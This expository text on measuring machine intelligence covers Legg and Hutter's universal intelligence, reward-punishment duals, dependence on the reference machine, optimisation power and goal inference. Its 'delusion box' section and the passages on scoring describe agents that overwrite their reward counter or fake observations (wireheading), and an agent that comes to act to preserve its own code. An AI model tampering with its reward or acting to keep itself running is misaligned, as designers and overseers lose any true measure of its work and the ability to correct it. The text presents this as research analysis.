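Russell and Subramanian treat utility as external to both the agent and its environment, because it defines the problem the designer has to solve. An agent need not contain a representation of the designer's utility function, and they judge the agent first by what it does.

Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess program that always chooses the right move but may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long to find it. The program would be perfect if only the quality of its moves mattered, but under tournament rules it loses on time. Russell and Subramanian treat a deadline mainly as a feature of the utility function, so the designer's standard counts this loss, while a standard taken from the program's own calculations would not.

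The designer can also compare the agent with a realistic upper limit. No personal computer can play chess with perfect rationality. But a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results against a given population of grandmasters. Such a program is *bounded-optimal*. For the food-collecting robot, the equivalent would be the best program its own processor could run, which is a fairer comparison than an ideal agent with unlimited time to think.

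In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) gives every agent a utility function, which assigns a value to the agent's history so far and need not equal the reward from the environment. Hibbard explains that Legg and Hutter's measure applies only to agents for which the two are equal, so that comparisons don't favour agents whose utility values are simply high. For example, a program whose utility is 1 at every moment, whatever happens, would get the highest possible score on its own utility even if it did nothing.

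Under a strict reading of this restriction, the food-collecting robot has no score, because its points for new places do not come from the environment the engineer set up. But the formula takes only a policy and a set of environments as inputs, so an evaluator can still calculate a number for the robot. The dispute is over whether that number measures the robot's intelligence.

Legg and Hutter judge agents entirely by results, so they would presumably score an agent against its designer's objective, whatever its internal reward. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for human by looking up its replies in a gigantic table, and argued that it would have no real intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that if a machine succeeds in a huge range of environments, it does not matter to them whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. On this view, an agent's internal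 reward is also just part of how it is built.

### Negative rewards and dual agents

Random behaviour scores zero under AIQ but gets a positive score under the original formula, which uses rewards between 0 and 1. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) allows rewards from −1 to 1, with negative rewards as punishments. It includes only computable environments in which every agent's expected total reward exists and lies between −1 and 1.

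For each agent π they define a *dual agent* $\bar\pi$, which behaves as π would if it mistook every reward for a punishment of the same size and every punishment for a reward. If s is a history of observations, rewards and actions, and $\bar s$ is the same history with the sign of every reward reversed, then

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid \bar s)$$

Each environment μ likewise has a *dual environment* $\bar\mu$, which responds to the agent's actions in the same way but reverses the sign of every reward. If a game gives a reward of 1 for a correct guess, its dual gives a reward of −1.

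Now put the dual agent in the dual environment. The environment reverses every reward and the agent misreads every reward, so the two reversals cancel and the agent acts exactly as the original agent would in the original environment. Every sequence of observations and actions has the same probability as before, but the rewards that the evaluator adds up have the opposite sign:

$$V_{\bar\mu}^{\bar\pi} = -V_\mu^\pi$$

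Reversing the signs twice restores the original, so $V_\mu^{\bar\pi} = -V_{\bar\mu}^{\pi}$ also holds. The dual agent's reward in the ordinary environment is the negative of the ordinary agent's reward in the dual environment.

To extend this to the whole measure, an environment and its dual must carry equal weight. That depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer whose programs determine complexity. Alexander and Hutter call a machine symmetric if $K(\mu) = K(\bar\mu)$ for every computable environment. They show how to build one by requiring each program to begin with the keyword POS or NEG, where NEG reverses the rewards. A program and its reversed twin then have the same length. (The first bit in AIQ does the same job.) With a symmetric machine,

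$$\Upsilon(\bar\pi) = \sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^{\bar\pi} = -\sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\bar\mu}^{\pi} = -\sum_\mu 2^{-K(\bar\mu)} V_{\bar\mu}^{\pi} = -\Upsilon(\pi)$$

The second step uses the rule for the dual agent in an ordinary environment, and the third uses the equal weights. The last step holds because the duals of all the environments are the same environments in a different order. The dual agent's score is therefore the negative of the original agent's score.

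Suppose an agent ignores reward, meaning that the rewards in its history do not affect the probability of any action. Reversing the signs of those rewards then does not change its behaviour, so the agent is its own dual. Its score must therefore equal minus its score, which means it is 0.

One round of the Two Coins Game with fair coins shows the cancellation. A player who always guesses 1 is right half the time, and so earns an average of 0.5 in the game and −0.5 in its dual. The game and its dual have equal weight, so the two scores sum to zero.

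The corollary also applies to players who are good at the game. A player who counts heads and switches to guessing 2 when the coins look bent learns from observations but ignores its winnings. In the dual game, it guesses just as well but is penalized for every correct guess. Its score over all environments is therefore exactly 0, the same as that of a player who guesses at random. An agent driven only by curiosity can also score 0, depending on how its curiosity works.

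This proof fails if rewards can only be between 0 and 1. The dual of a game that gives a reward of 1 would have to give −1, and the set contains no such game, so nothing cancels the 0.5 that the player earns by always guessing 1. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter instead reverse a game by replacing each reward r with 1 − r. This keeps rewards between 0 and 1, and in their discounted version of the measure a symmetric choice of weights can place a random agent at 1/2. It would not work in the original version, where total reward can never exceed 1, because a game that never gave any reward would become one that gave 1 in every round.

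### The signed score and its absolute value

A player who tries to guess wrong should say 0 or 2 when the coins are fair. Either guess is wrong 75% of the time, so the player achieves its own aim in three rounds out of four while earning only 0.25. (The aim is an easy one, since random guesses are wrong two thirds of the time.)

Suppose that two players have each played enough rounds to tell from their winnings and losses whether they are in the game or its dual. One tries to get as much reward as possible and the other as little as possible. In one further round, their expected rewards are these:

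| Player | Two Coins Game | Dual game | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Seeks reward | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Avoids reward | 0.25 | −0.50 | −0.25 |

In the dual game, a correct guess costs money, so the player who seeks reward guesses 0, which is rarely correct. The player who avoids reward is the dual of the player who seeks it, and their sums are opposite, as the theorem requires.

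Alexander and Hutter offer two readings of a negative score. The signed score measures performance, so an agent that consistently collects punishments performs badly. The absolute value measures how consistently an agent can push its reward towards either extreme, and both players score 0.25 on it. They compare the second player to someone who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test. That is as hard as getting every question right, so the examiner might charitably assume that the mistakes were deliberate. Alexander and Hutter call the two measures equally valid and decline to choose between them.

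If an evaluator knows that an agent's score is negative, the agent is as useful as its dual, because reversing its rewards would make it work in the evaluator's favour. But the evaluator may have no way to find out the sign. Alexander and Hutter describe a symmetric machine for which no program can compute the sign of every agent's score, because such a program would also solve the halting problem. That problem, deciding whether any given program will ever stop, is provably unsolvable. They leave open whether some other symmetric machine avoids this difficulty.

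Taking the absolute value of the score helps only with agents whose aim is the exact opposite of the evaluator's. A robot that ignores outside reward and explores still scores 0. The absolute value can also miss ability in an agent that does respond to reward. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proves that the score of a weighted mixture of agents is the weighted average of their scores. An agent might toss a coin at the start of each game, then seek reward for the whole game on heads and avoid it on tails. In the example above, its score is the average of 0.25 and −0.25, which is 0, although it plays skilfully every time.

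### A capable agent with another aim

The main objection to the external score is that a capable agent with other aims can look incapable. Legg and Hutter consider an agent that has no objective, or no desire to use its intelligence in a way that affects its environment. They accept that it might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but argue that its intelligence would be unobservable and "of no practical consequence".

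This is a reasonable answer for a machine that sits still, but the food-collecting robot visibly uses its intelligence all afternoon as it opens doors and finds the gap behind the cupboard. In the earlier example, the same robot brought back 2 items of food when it earned points for new places, and 9 when its internal reward combined new places with food. An engineer who judged the robot's ability by the first result might have thrown it away.

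Legg and Hutter themselves raise a similar worry about tests of animal intelligence, which may favour human senses, movements and motivations because people devise them. Rats, for example, learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through their other senses. A rat that fails a visual test may be able to solve the same problem by smell, and a rat that does not want the food on offer may be able to solve it for a different reward.

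A better defence of the external score is that universal intelligence covers a wide range of environments. When rewards and punishments are treated alike, every environment that rewards exploring is matched by one that punishes it equally. The robot explores just as much in both, so the rewards and punishments cancel and it scores 0. That score reflects a real limitation, because the robot cannot take up a new goal, however good it is at getting through doors.

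Whether this limitation should count against the robot's intelligence depends on what the evaluator needs to know. The external score on food is the right measure for someone who wants to use the robot as it is, because they need to know how much food it will bring back. But a universal score of 0 would not show whether the robot could get through a locked door. Finding that out would take a test designed to bring out abilities that the agent does not use on the set task. A low external score is good evidence that an agent does not serve a purpose, but much weaker evidence that it is unable to.

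### How the reference machine can change the ranking

Two evaluators who both use external reward may still rank the same agents differently if they weight the environments differently. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008), an extended version of a paper published in 2009, proves that for any environment, a suitable reference machine can make almost the whole score depend on that environment.

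One can choose an environment and build a machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces it. That environment then has complexity 1 and weight 1/2. If every other program on the machine starts with a run of 21 zeros, all the other environments together weigh less than a millionth. An agent's universal intelligence is then half its reward in the chosen environment, plus a negligible amount.

Suppose one robot brings back 10% of the food in a building and visits 95% of the places, while another brings back 90% of the food and visits 30% of the places, and both behave this way whatever the building rewards. If the reference machine gives weight 1/2 to the environment that rewards food, the robots score about 0.05 and 0.45. If it gives that weight to the environment that rewards visits instead, they score about 0.475 and 0.15. Choosing the reference machine can thus amount to choosing the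 objective, even though the formula appears to cover every objective at once.

Leike and Hutter show that even AIXI can score near the minimum. In their example environment, AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 for ever, and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever. If that environment has 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. They also prove that for any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some choice of machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

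Symmetry between reward and punishment does not solve the problem. If Hibbard's machine also required the keywords POS and NEG, the chosen environment and its dual would each have a quarter of the weight, and together they would still determine the ranking.

A measure that gives every environment the same weight does not distinguish between agents. Hibbard considers a finite set of environments that never return to an earlier state, and weights all those of the same size equally. Every agent then gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. For any environment in which an action leads to a high reward, the set contains another that is identical up to that point but gives a low reward. The past therefore carries no information about the future, and learning from it doesn't help an agent.

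These machines are deliberately perverse, and Leike and Hutter call theirs unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural one. They suggest requiring that the chosen machine and some standard machine each be able to simulate the other with a short program, but note that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine.

Experiments suggest less dependence on the choice of machine, but the evidence is limited. Legg and Veness got qualitatively the same results when they changed the number of symbols on the BF tape from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, and when they swapped the order of reward and observation. But they tried only variants of one machine, and they still call dependence on the machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure. They also mention experiments by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people did no better than a simple Q-learner in small environments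 with random connections. Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than people.

Simplicity weighting also matters on ordinary machines, as Deep Blue's low score showed. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, points out that almost all environments have complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. Hibbard adds that a lucky early move in a very simple environment may count for more than good decisions in a very difficult one.

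A designer with a particular use in mind can avoid much of this trouble by setting the weights according to where the agent will work, as Russell and Subramanian's p(E) allows. Alexander and Hutter suggest that dependence on the machine could even be useful, because an evaluator interested in chess could choose a machine on which chess-related environments have the shortest programs. For a more general test, Legg and Veness suggest a machine that resembles the real world, so that each challenge comes up about as often as in reality. They add that such a machine would be far harder to build, and they chose BF for their first tests because it is simple.

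## Scoring an agent against its own reward

To score the food-collecting robot on its own reward, an evaluator has to know what that reward is. Suppose the robot's code shows that it earns one point for each new place it reaches. The evaluator then runs the robot in a sample of buildings as before, but adds up these points instead of the food. If the robot's learning program discounts later points, the evaluator applies the same discount so that the total measures what the program optimizes. A robot that reaches 95 of the 100 places in a building scores 0.95 there, regardless of how much food it brings back.

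### The case for an agent's own goals

People often judge each other this way. They don't consider a successful musician unintelligent for not becoming an accountant. The psychologist Robert Sternberg defines "successful intelligence" as skill at getting what one wants out of life, within one's own society and culture. One person may want good grades, and another a career in basketball or acting. Legg and Hutter quote this among the ten definitions from which they derived their own, and they accept that individuals' goals may vary. But unlike Sternberg's definition, their formula takes the goal from the environment.

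Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives a more general reason to separate an agent's intelligence from its goals. He uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve any goal. According to his *orthogonality thesis*, more or less any level of intelligence could therefore go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, an extremely intelligent machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

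The thesis has some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also doesn't claim that every possible combination of intelligence and goals is easy to build.

One objection to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is truly good and change its goals accordingly. The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without some desire. If Hume was right, discovering what is good would not be enough to change the agent's goals. Bostrom adds that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong, because an agent might have other desires strong enough to override any motivation that came from its moral beliefs.

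Another objection is that some goals are irrational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. When he plans ahead, he prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Bostrom takes no position on whether this is irrational. The man could still be an excellent planner, which would make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

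If the orthogonality thesis is right, an agent's failure at someone else's goal is weak evidence about its skill. But success at its own goal doesn't necessarily measure that skill either. Bostrom defines intelligence as a skill, whereas an internal score measures results. A superb planner will score nothing if its goal is impossible, and an agent that does no planning may get the maximum score if its goal is easy enough.

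### Constant reward

The easiest goal is one that an agent cannot fail to achieve. Hibbard's program, for example, has a utility of 1 at every moment, so it gets a perfect internal score without doing anything.

External rewards can also fail to distinguish between policies. Legg and Hutter describe a complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so every policy is optimal. This does little harm to their measure of universal intelligence, because that environment is one of infinitely many and adds the same amount to every agent's total. But when an evaluator scores an agent only by its internal reward, that reward may be constant, and then every policy gets the same score.

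### The delusion box

An agent whose reward depends on its actions may find a way to make that reward constant. Legg and Hutter noted that an agent in full control of its reward could give itself the maximum, and they suggest that the human equivalent might be taking drugs.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, work out what various kinds of agent would do with this sort of control. They imagine a *delusion box*, a device that all signals from the world pass through before reaching the agent. Each of the agent's actions combines an ordinary action in the world with a program that sets how the box alters the incoming signal. Initially, the box changes nothing.

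Ring and Orseau consider four ideal learners modelled on AIXI, which differ in what they maximise:

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward signal | Sets the reward to 1 permanently |
| Goal-seeking | Early achievement of a goal, judged by its observations | Produces observations that satisfy the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Number of inputs predicted correctly | Produces a predictable sequence |
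| Knowledge-seeking | Knowledge of its environment at a future time | Avoids constant use |

The reinforcement-learning agent has to weigh the box against honest work. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box being there, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects if the box is there but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step, since the reward will be 1 if the box exists. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, which generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once

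$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that expects an honest reward of 0.5 will use the box by the time it is about 67% sure that the box exists. One that expects 0.9 may wait until it is 91% sure.

Each step of delay halves the value of success for the goal-seeking agent. Suppose it could either actually reach the goal in 10 steps or fake success with a sequence of 3 observations. Faking is better if the probability of a box exceeds $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128.

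The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because real observations might surprise it. The knowledge-seeking agent prefers surprising observations because it learns most from them, and it can learn nothing more about the world beyond the box from a signal that it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau's argument covers only a version of this agent that already knows its environment, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

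Ring and Orseau also compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a drug user, but point out that it can still reason and receive information because it only needs to overwrite its reward. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents must also replace their view of the world, which the researchers consider closer to the human case.

Suppose the food-collecting robot discovers that it can write to the counter that holds its points. It sets the counter to 100 and stops moving. Its internal score rises from 0.95 to 1.00, although it no longer explores. The calculation is correct, since the robot has maximised the quantity its code specifies.

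An agent that controls its own reward can still need ability to keep it. Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and change the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement for its code is a simpleton program that always sets the reward to 0. The best possible reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like one that aims only to survive, because it gets its reward of 1 only while its code stays intact. In a dangerous world, its internal score would depend on how well it foresaw and avoided threats, but in a safe world the score would be perfect and we could learn almost nothing about the agent from it.

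*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes a way to prevent this behaviour, often called "wireheading" by analogy with a wire that stimulates the brain's reward centres. An agent would calculate its utility from its model of the environment instead of directly from its input. A robot built this way would value having visited places according to its map of the building, so changing a counter would not increase its utility. This works only if the model is accurate, but Hibbard argues that an inaccurate model causes much simpler disasters, such as a person shooting himself in the head because he mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

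An evaluator can similarly count the places the robot has visited and ignore the number in its counter. The robot that stopped moving would then score close to 0. But the evaluator would be scoring an interpretation of what the signal is supposed to track, not the signal itself. That interpretation is obvious for a robot that counts rooms, but much less clear for an animal whose reward is a feeling of satiety, because the evaluator could measure calories, stomach fullness or the feeling.

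### Totals with no common unit

Even without tampering, raw totals from different reward functions are not comparable. Suppose two robots explore in the same way, but one gets 1 point for each new place and the other gets 10. After each robot has visited 95 places, their totals are 95 and 950 points. A bonus of 5 points at the start of each day would raise both totals without affecting either robot's choices.

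*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an essay on measuring how strongly an agent steers towards its goals, traces this problem to the theorem usually used to justify utility functions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's choices between gambles meet certain conditions, it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function $u$. But $au + b$ describes the same choices for any positive number $a$ and any number $b$, so only ratios of differences in utility are meaningful. Likewise, 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C, but a rise from 10°C to 20°C is twice as large as a rise from 20°C to 25°C, whether measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

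Universal intelligence doesn't have this difficulty, because every agent faces the same environments and receives rewards on the same scale. Internal scores have no common scale when agents have different reward functions.

### A test of only one goal

Using a fixed internal reward also removes most of the variety from the test. The evaluator can still move the robot from an office to a school to a warehouse, but the robot gets rewarded for the same thing in every building. Tests of universal intelligence vary the reward as well as the surroundings.

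Deep Blue's universal intelligence is very low, but if its internal reward is for winning at chess, its internal score is close to the maximum. Legg and Hutter remark that if someone changed the rules of chess, Deep Blue would be useless without a lot of human intervention, whereas its opponent, the world champion Garry Kasparov, would still be a formidable player. A test that rewards only winning at ordinary chess cannot detect this difference.

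The evaluator could restore the variety by repeatedly changing the reward in the robot's code and rerunning the robot each time. This would be a good test of the robot's learning program, but the evaluator would then be choosing the rewards, and the result would be close to the universal intelligence of the learning program alone.

### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes a measure that uses an agent's own preferences but does not add up its reward. It measures how small a target the agent has hit. The evaluator ranks all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences, finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one it achieved, and converts this fraction to bits:

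$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = \log_2 \frac{1}{P(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x)}$$

Here x is the outcome the agent achieved, and P is the probability that an outcome picked at random from the possible ones would be at least as good. Each additional bit means the target was half as large.

Suppose a robot can end the day in any of eight rooms, all equally likely if it wanders at random. It prefers the kitchen, which gives a reward of 1, and each of the other rooms gives a different, smaller reward. Its optimisation power depends on where it ends up:

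| Room reached | Rooms at least as good | Fraction | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best (kitchen) | 1 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Second best | 2 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Fourth best | 4 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Worst | 8 | 1 | 0 bits |

If the robot reaches the kitchen, it scores $\log_2(8) = 3$ bits. An indifferent robot gets a reward of 1 in every room. Wherever it stops, all eight rooms are at least as good, so it scores $\log_2(1) = 0$ bits. Both robots have a raw score of 1, but their optimisation power differs. Making the rewards ten times as large would not change either robot's optimisation power, because it depends only on the order of the rewards.

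Chance performance scores above 0 bits. A robot that shared the preference for the kitchen but wandered at random would sometimes get there by luck, and its score would average about 1.09 bits over the eight rooms. An evaluator should compare the kitchen-seeking robot's 3 bits with this average rather than with 0.

Using only the order of outcomes also ignores how much better one is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that the second-best of three outcomes ought to count for more if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. The essay therefore considers a variant that measures how much of the expected utility above the worst outcome comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. If the rewards for the eight rooms are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7, the best room accounts for 7/28 of this utility, and reaching it scores 2 bits.

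This variant depends on outcomes that never happen. If the evaluator adds an imaginary ninth room with a reward of −1,000 and a probability of zero, the score for reaching the best room rises from 2 bits to almost 3. (The essay says that an addition like this makes the score arbitrarily low, but under its definition the score approaches the value from ranking alone.)

### What a baseline leaves unrepaired

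Comparing an agent with a randomly selected program removes the credit for reward that arrives whatever the agent does, and it makes the choice of reward units irrelevant. But the agent still gets credit for reward it gives itself by tampering. If a random program has a one-in-a-million chance of setting the robot's counter to its maximum, a robot that does so scores about 20 bits.

Easy goals are also a problem, because an outcome can be improbable without being difficult to bring about. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons that are equally easy to press. One brings about the best possible world by the agent's standards and the other delivers a taco, but pressing the first is worth vastly more bits. Ring and Orseau mention a robot that gets a reward for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and so learns to turn in circles. Few random sequences of movements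 would produce a perfect circle, so the robot might score highly for something a two-line program could do.

An agent's score also depends on how particular its preferences are. Suppose another robot takes the same route to the kitchen but would get the same reward in any of four rooms. It scores 1 bit instead of 3, although its behaviour is identical.

The choice of outcome space can matter even more. If the evaluator includes the 1,016 rooms of a neighbouring office block and counts every room equally, the kitchen becomes one room in 1,024, and the same trip is worth 10 bits. It helps to weight each outcome by how likely it would be without the agent's efforts, since a wandering robot would almost never end up in the office block. But someone has to work out those probabilities. The reader who imagined the buttons notes that a taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, and suspects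 that finding the right default probabilities is the entire problem.

Yudkowsky also discusses the baseline that people use intuitively. They tend to discount a solution that seems obvious to them, even if it would be very hard for a chimpanzee to find. He suggests that many people said machines were not intelligent at all partly because they were comparing them with ordinary human thought rather than with random selection.

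When a reader objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals, Yudkowsky replied that he would define intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". This definition accounts for the resources an agent uses and requires it to succeed at more than one kind of task, so the number of bits in a single domain isn't enough to measure intelligence. It also restores the variety of tasks that a single internal reward lacks.

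The measure also depends on knowing the agent's preferences in advance. Otherwise, an evaluator could look at any sequence of 30 coin tosses, decide that some agent had wanted exactly that sequence, and count it as 30 bits of optimisation. The evaluator cannot do this when the reward is already in the robot's code.

### Percentiles and shares of the gap

To compare agents with different rewards, an evaluator has to put their results on a common scale. One option is the percentile, the proportion of possible policies that would do worse on the agent's own reward. Yudkowsky similarly suggests rating a plan by how improbably high its expected utility is among all possible plans. If the evaluator converts the percentile to bits, a policy in the top eighth scores at least 3 bits, and one in the top thousandth scores about 10.

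The other way is to calculate how much of the gap between random behaviour and the best possible behaviour the agent has closed:

$$\text{share of the gap} = \frac{V^{\text{agent}} - V^{\text{random}}}{V^{\text{best}} - V^{\text{random}}}$$

Each V is an expected total of the same internal reward. If a robot would visit 40 places by moving randomly and could visit 100 at best, then visiting 95 gives it a score of (95 − 40) / (100 − 40), or 0.92. If the reward is instead 10 points for each place plus a fixed bonus of 5, the score is (955 − 405) / (1,005 − 405), which is still 0.92. The formula gives 0/0 for an agent with a constant reward, which seems right because such a reward provides no test of the agent.

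The two scales can disagree sharply, as these invented figures show:

| Internal reward | Random | Agent | Best | Share of gap | Policies it beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places visited, out of 100 | 40 | 95 | 100 | 0.92 | 99.9% |
| Minutes upright, out of 100 | 99 | 99.5 | 100 | 0.50 | 60% |
| Chess games won against a champion, out of 100 | 0 | 5 | 100 | 0.05 | 99.9999% |

The chess player has closed only a twentieth of the gap, but its percentile is high because almost no other policy does as well. An evaluator can also estimate a percentile without knowing what perfect play looks like. However, the result depends on which policies are in the comparison, and the same player would look ordinary among programs written to play chess.

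The share of the gap measures how much of the possible improvement over random behaviour the agent has achieved, which a percentile does not. It can be misleading when the gap is small. For example, the agent that stays upright scores 0.50 for an improvement of half a minute, which might be luck.

Tampering distorts this scale too. If the robot's counter can hold up to 1,000 points and the robot can write to it, the best possible policy is to fill the counter. The score of a robot that visits 95 places without tampering then drops from 0.92 to 55/960, or about 0.06. The evaluator can avoid this only by excluding tampering from the permitted policies, because the robot's own reward does not exclude it.

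Two recent measures of how strongly an agent pursues a given goal adapt these ideas. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the share of the gap but replaces the best possible result with the best that the agent's own capabilities would allow. A weak agent that does its best can therefore score 1, and a score above 1 means the evaluator has misjudged its capabilities. The measure helps show whether an agent is trying, but by design it removes the differences in ability that a measure of intelligence should detect.

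*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) starts from a set of model policies, which contains the most random policy that achieves each level of success at the goal. These levels run from the worst possible to the best, so an agent that consistently minimises a utility function can score as high as one that maximises it, unless the evaluator makes the score negative for any policy that does worse than random.

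If an agent's reward is known and hard to tamper with, the share of the gap is probably the more informative scale when the evaluator can work out the best possible result. When the evaluator cannot, as in chess, a percentile expressed in bits is more practical. On either scale, Deep Blue would score high for playing chess without being tested on anything else.

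## Inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour

An evaluator can look up Deep Blue's goal in its code, but a squirrel has no code, and nobody wrote a goal into the billions of numbers that make up a large neural network. To score the squirrel or the network against its own objective, the evaluator has to infer that objective from its behaviour.

An agent's behaviour alone does not determine its objective. Suppose a robot repeatedly bumps into the same wall. A utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of bumps and 0 to everything else makes the robot a complete success. An evaluator can write such a function for any behaviour, so if the evaluator may choose the objective after watching the agent, every agent can get a perfect score.

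### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a policy that maximises it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with a policy and looks for the reward. In an early treatment of the problem, published in 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that the agent already behaves optimally. A reward then fits the behaviour if, in every situation s, the action the agent takes, π(s), is worth at least as much as any alternative action a:

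$$Q(s, \pi(s)) \;\ge\; Q(s, a)$$

Here Q is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted, if the agent takes the given action once and then follows its usual policy.

Suppose a robot can be in a hall or a kitchen, and at each step it can stay or move to the other room. It always goes to the kitchen and stays there. If each room gives a fixed reward per step, leaving the kitchen for one step swaps one kitchen reward for one hall reward. The inequality therefore requires only that the kitchen's reward be at least as large as the hall's. Rewards of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall fit, and so do 3 and −50. Rewards of 7 and 7 also fit, although the robot would then have no reason to prefer either room.

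Ng and Russell noted that a constant reward fits any behaviour, and proposed a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. It prefers rewards that make any departure from the observed behaviour lose as much reward as possible, with a penalty for large values. This sensibly rules out constant rewards such as 7 and 7, but the observer chooses the rule rather than inferring it from the robot's behaviour.

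Assuming optimal behaviour is a bigger problem for an evaluator of intelligence than choosing among rewards. If the evaluator infers a robot's reward by assuming that the robot maximises it, then scores the robot on that reward, the score will be perfect whatever the robot did.

### Goals and rationality together

The obvious remedy is to let the agent make mistakes. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that the observer then faces a worse problem. They describe an agent as a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward into a policy. The observer sees only the result:

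$$p(R) = \pi$$

Many pairs of planner and reward give the same policy. The food-collecting robot visited 95 of 100 places and brought back 2 of 20 items of food, and all these explanations fit its movements exactly:

| Assumed reward | Assumed planner | Internal score |
|---|---|---|
| A point for each new place | Good | 0.95 |
| A point for each item of food | Poor | 0.10 |
| A point for each place left unvisited | Very bad | 0.05 |
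| 1 for exactly these movements, otherwise 0 | Perfect | 1.00 |
| 0 whatever happens | Follows a fixed routine | None |

Watching for longer would not help. The argument holds even if the observer knows what the robot would do in every possible situation, because each explanation can be adjusted to match the whole policy.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor does not pick out the sensible explanation of an agent's behaviour. Any planner and reward that generate a policy must contain enough information to produce it. The "perfect planner" explanation needs a program for the policy plus a few lines that reward whatever the program does, so it can never be much longer than the sensible explanation. It may well be shorter, because the sensible explanation must also specify how to distinguish the robot's wishes from its mistakes.

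People can infer each other's goals because they make assumptions they can't get from observation, for example, that someone who regrets a purchase probably made a mistake. An evaluator needs similar assumptions to separate a robot's goal from its ability, and the proposals that follow differ mainly in their assumptions.

### Charging for a complicated goal

A reward for exactly one sequence of bumps looks like cheating because the reward specifies the whole behaviour. *Goal-directed intelligence*, a measure based on description length, removes the benefit of this trick by counting the goal's complexity against the agent. An agent scores well only if its behaviour is much more complex than the goal and beliefs that explain it.

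The definition uses a measure, C, that adds terms for computing time and memory to the length of the program. Length alone would not work for agents with computable beliefs, because "do whatever is best for this goal, given these beliefs" is a short program if running time is ignored. A perfect chess player would then be hardly more complex than the rules of chess. The time term is logarithmic, so a brute-force search through all strings of n bits adds about as much to C as writing the right n bits into the program.

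In a slightly rearranged form, the goal-directed intelligence of a policy π is

$$g(\pi) = \max_{U,\,\zeta} \Big[\, \min_{\pi'} C(\pi') \;-\; C(U) \;-\; D(\zeta_0 \,\|\, \zeta) \,\Big]$$

- U is a candidate utility function, and C(U) is its cost.
- ζ is a candidate set of beliefs about the environment. D measures how far those beliefs are from ζ₀, a default that favours simple environments.
- π′ ranges over every policy that does at least as well as π on U, given the beliefs ζ. The minimum is the cost of the cheapest of them.
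- The maximum picks the goal and beliefs that show the agent in the best light.

In an invented example, a robot opens a safe on its first attempt. The safe has only one working 40-bit code, which a short arithmetic test identifies. Any policy that does as well must either contain the code or search about a trillion possibilities, and either counts as about 40 bits. Moving to the safe and typing the code adds another 20, for a total of 60. If the goal "safe open" takes 5 bits to specify and the beliefs about the safe and its test take 25, the robot scores 60 − 5 − 25 = 30 bits. A second robot follows a random list of 60 left and right turns. Its policy also takes about 60 bits to specify, but so does a reward for exactly those turns, so it scores about 0.

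The safe works as an example because checking a code is far easier than finding one. An agent gets no credit under the definition for reaching a goal that is no harder to reach than to state. It also gets none for mediocre results that a simple policy could match, so the definition measures intelligence as well as the pursuit of a goal. With the goal and beliefs fixed, the definition is in effect optimisation power applied to policies instead of outcomes.

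The definition depends less on the choice of reference machine than universal intelligence does. Changing the machine shifts every score by at most a fixed number of bits, which matters little for agents that score far above that number. A version that doesn't penalise computing time also works, because its default beliefs cover every computable environment and no program can act perfectly on such beliefs, as with AIXI.

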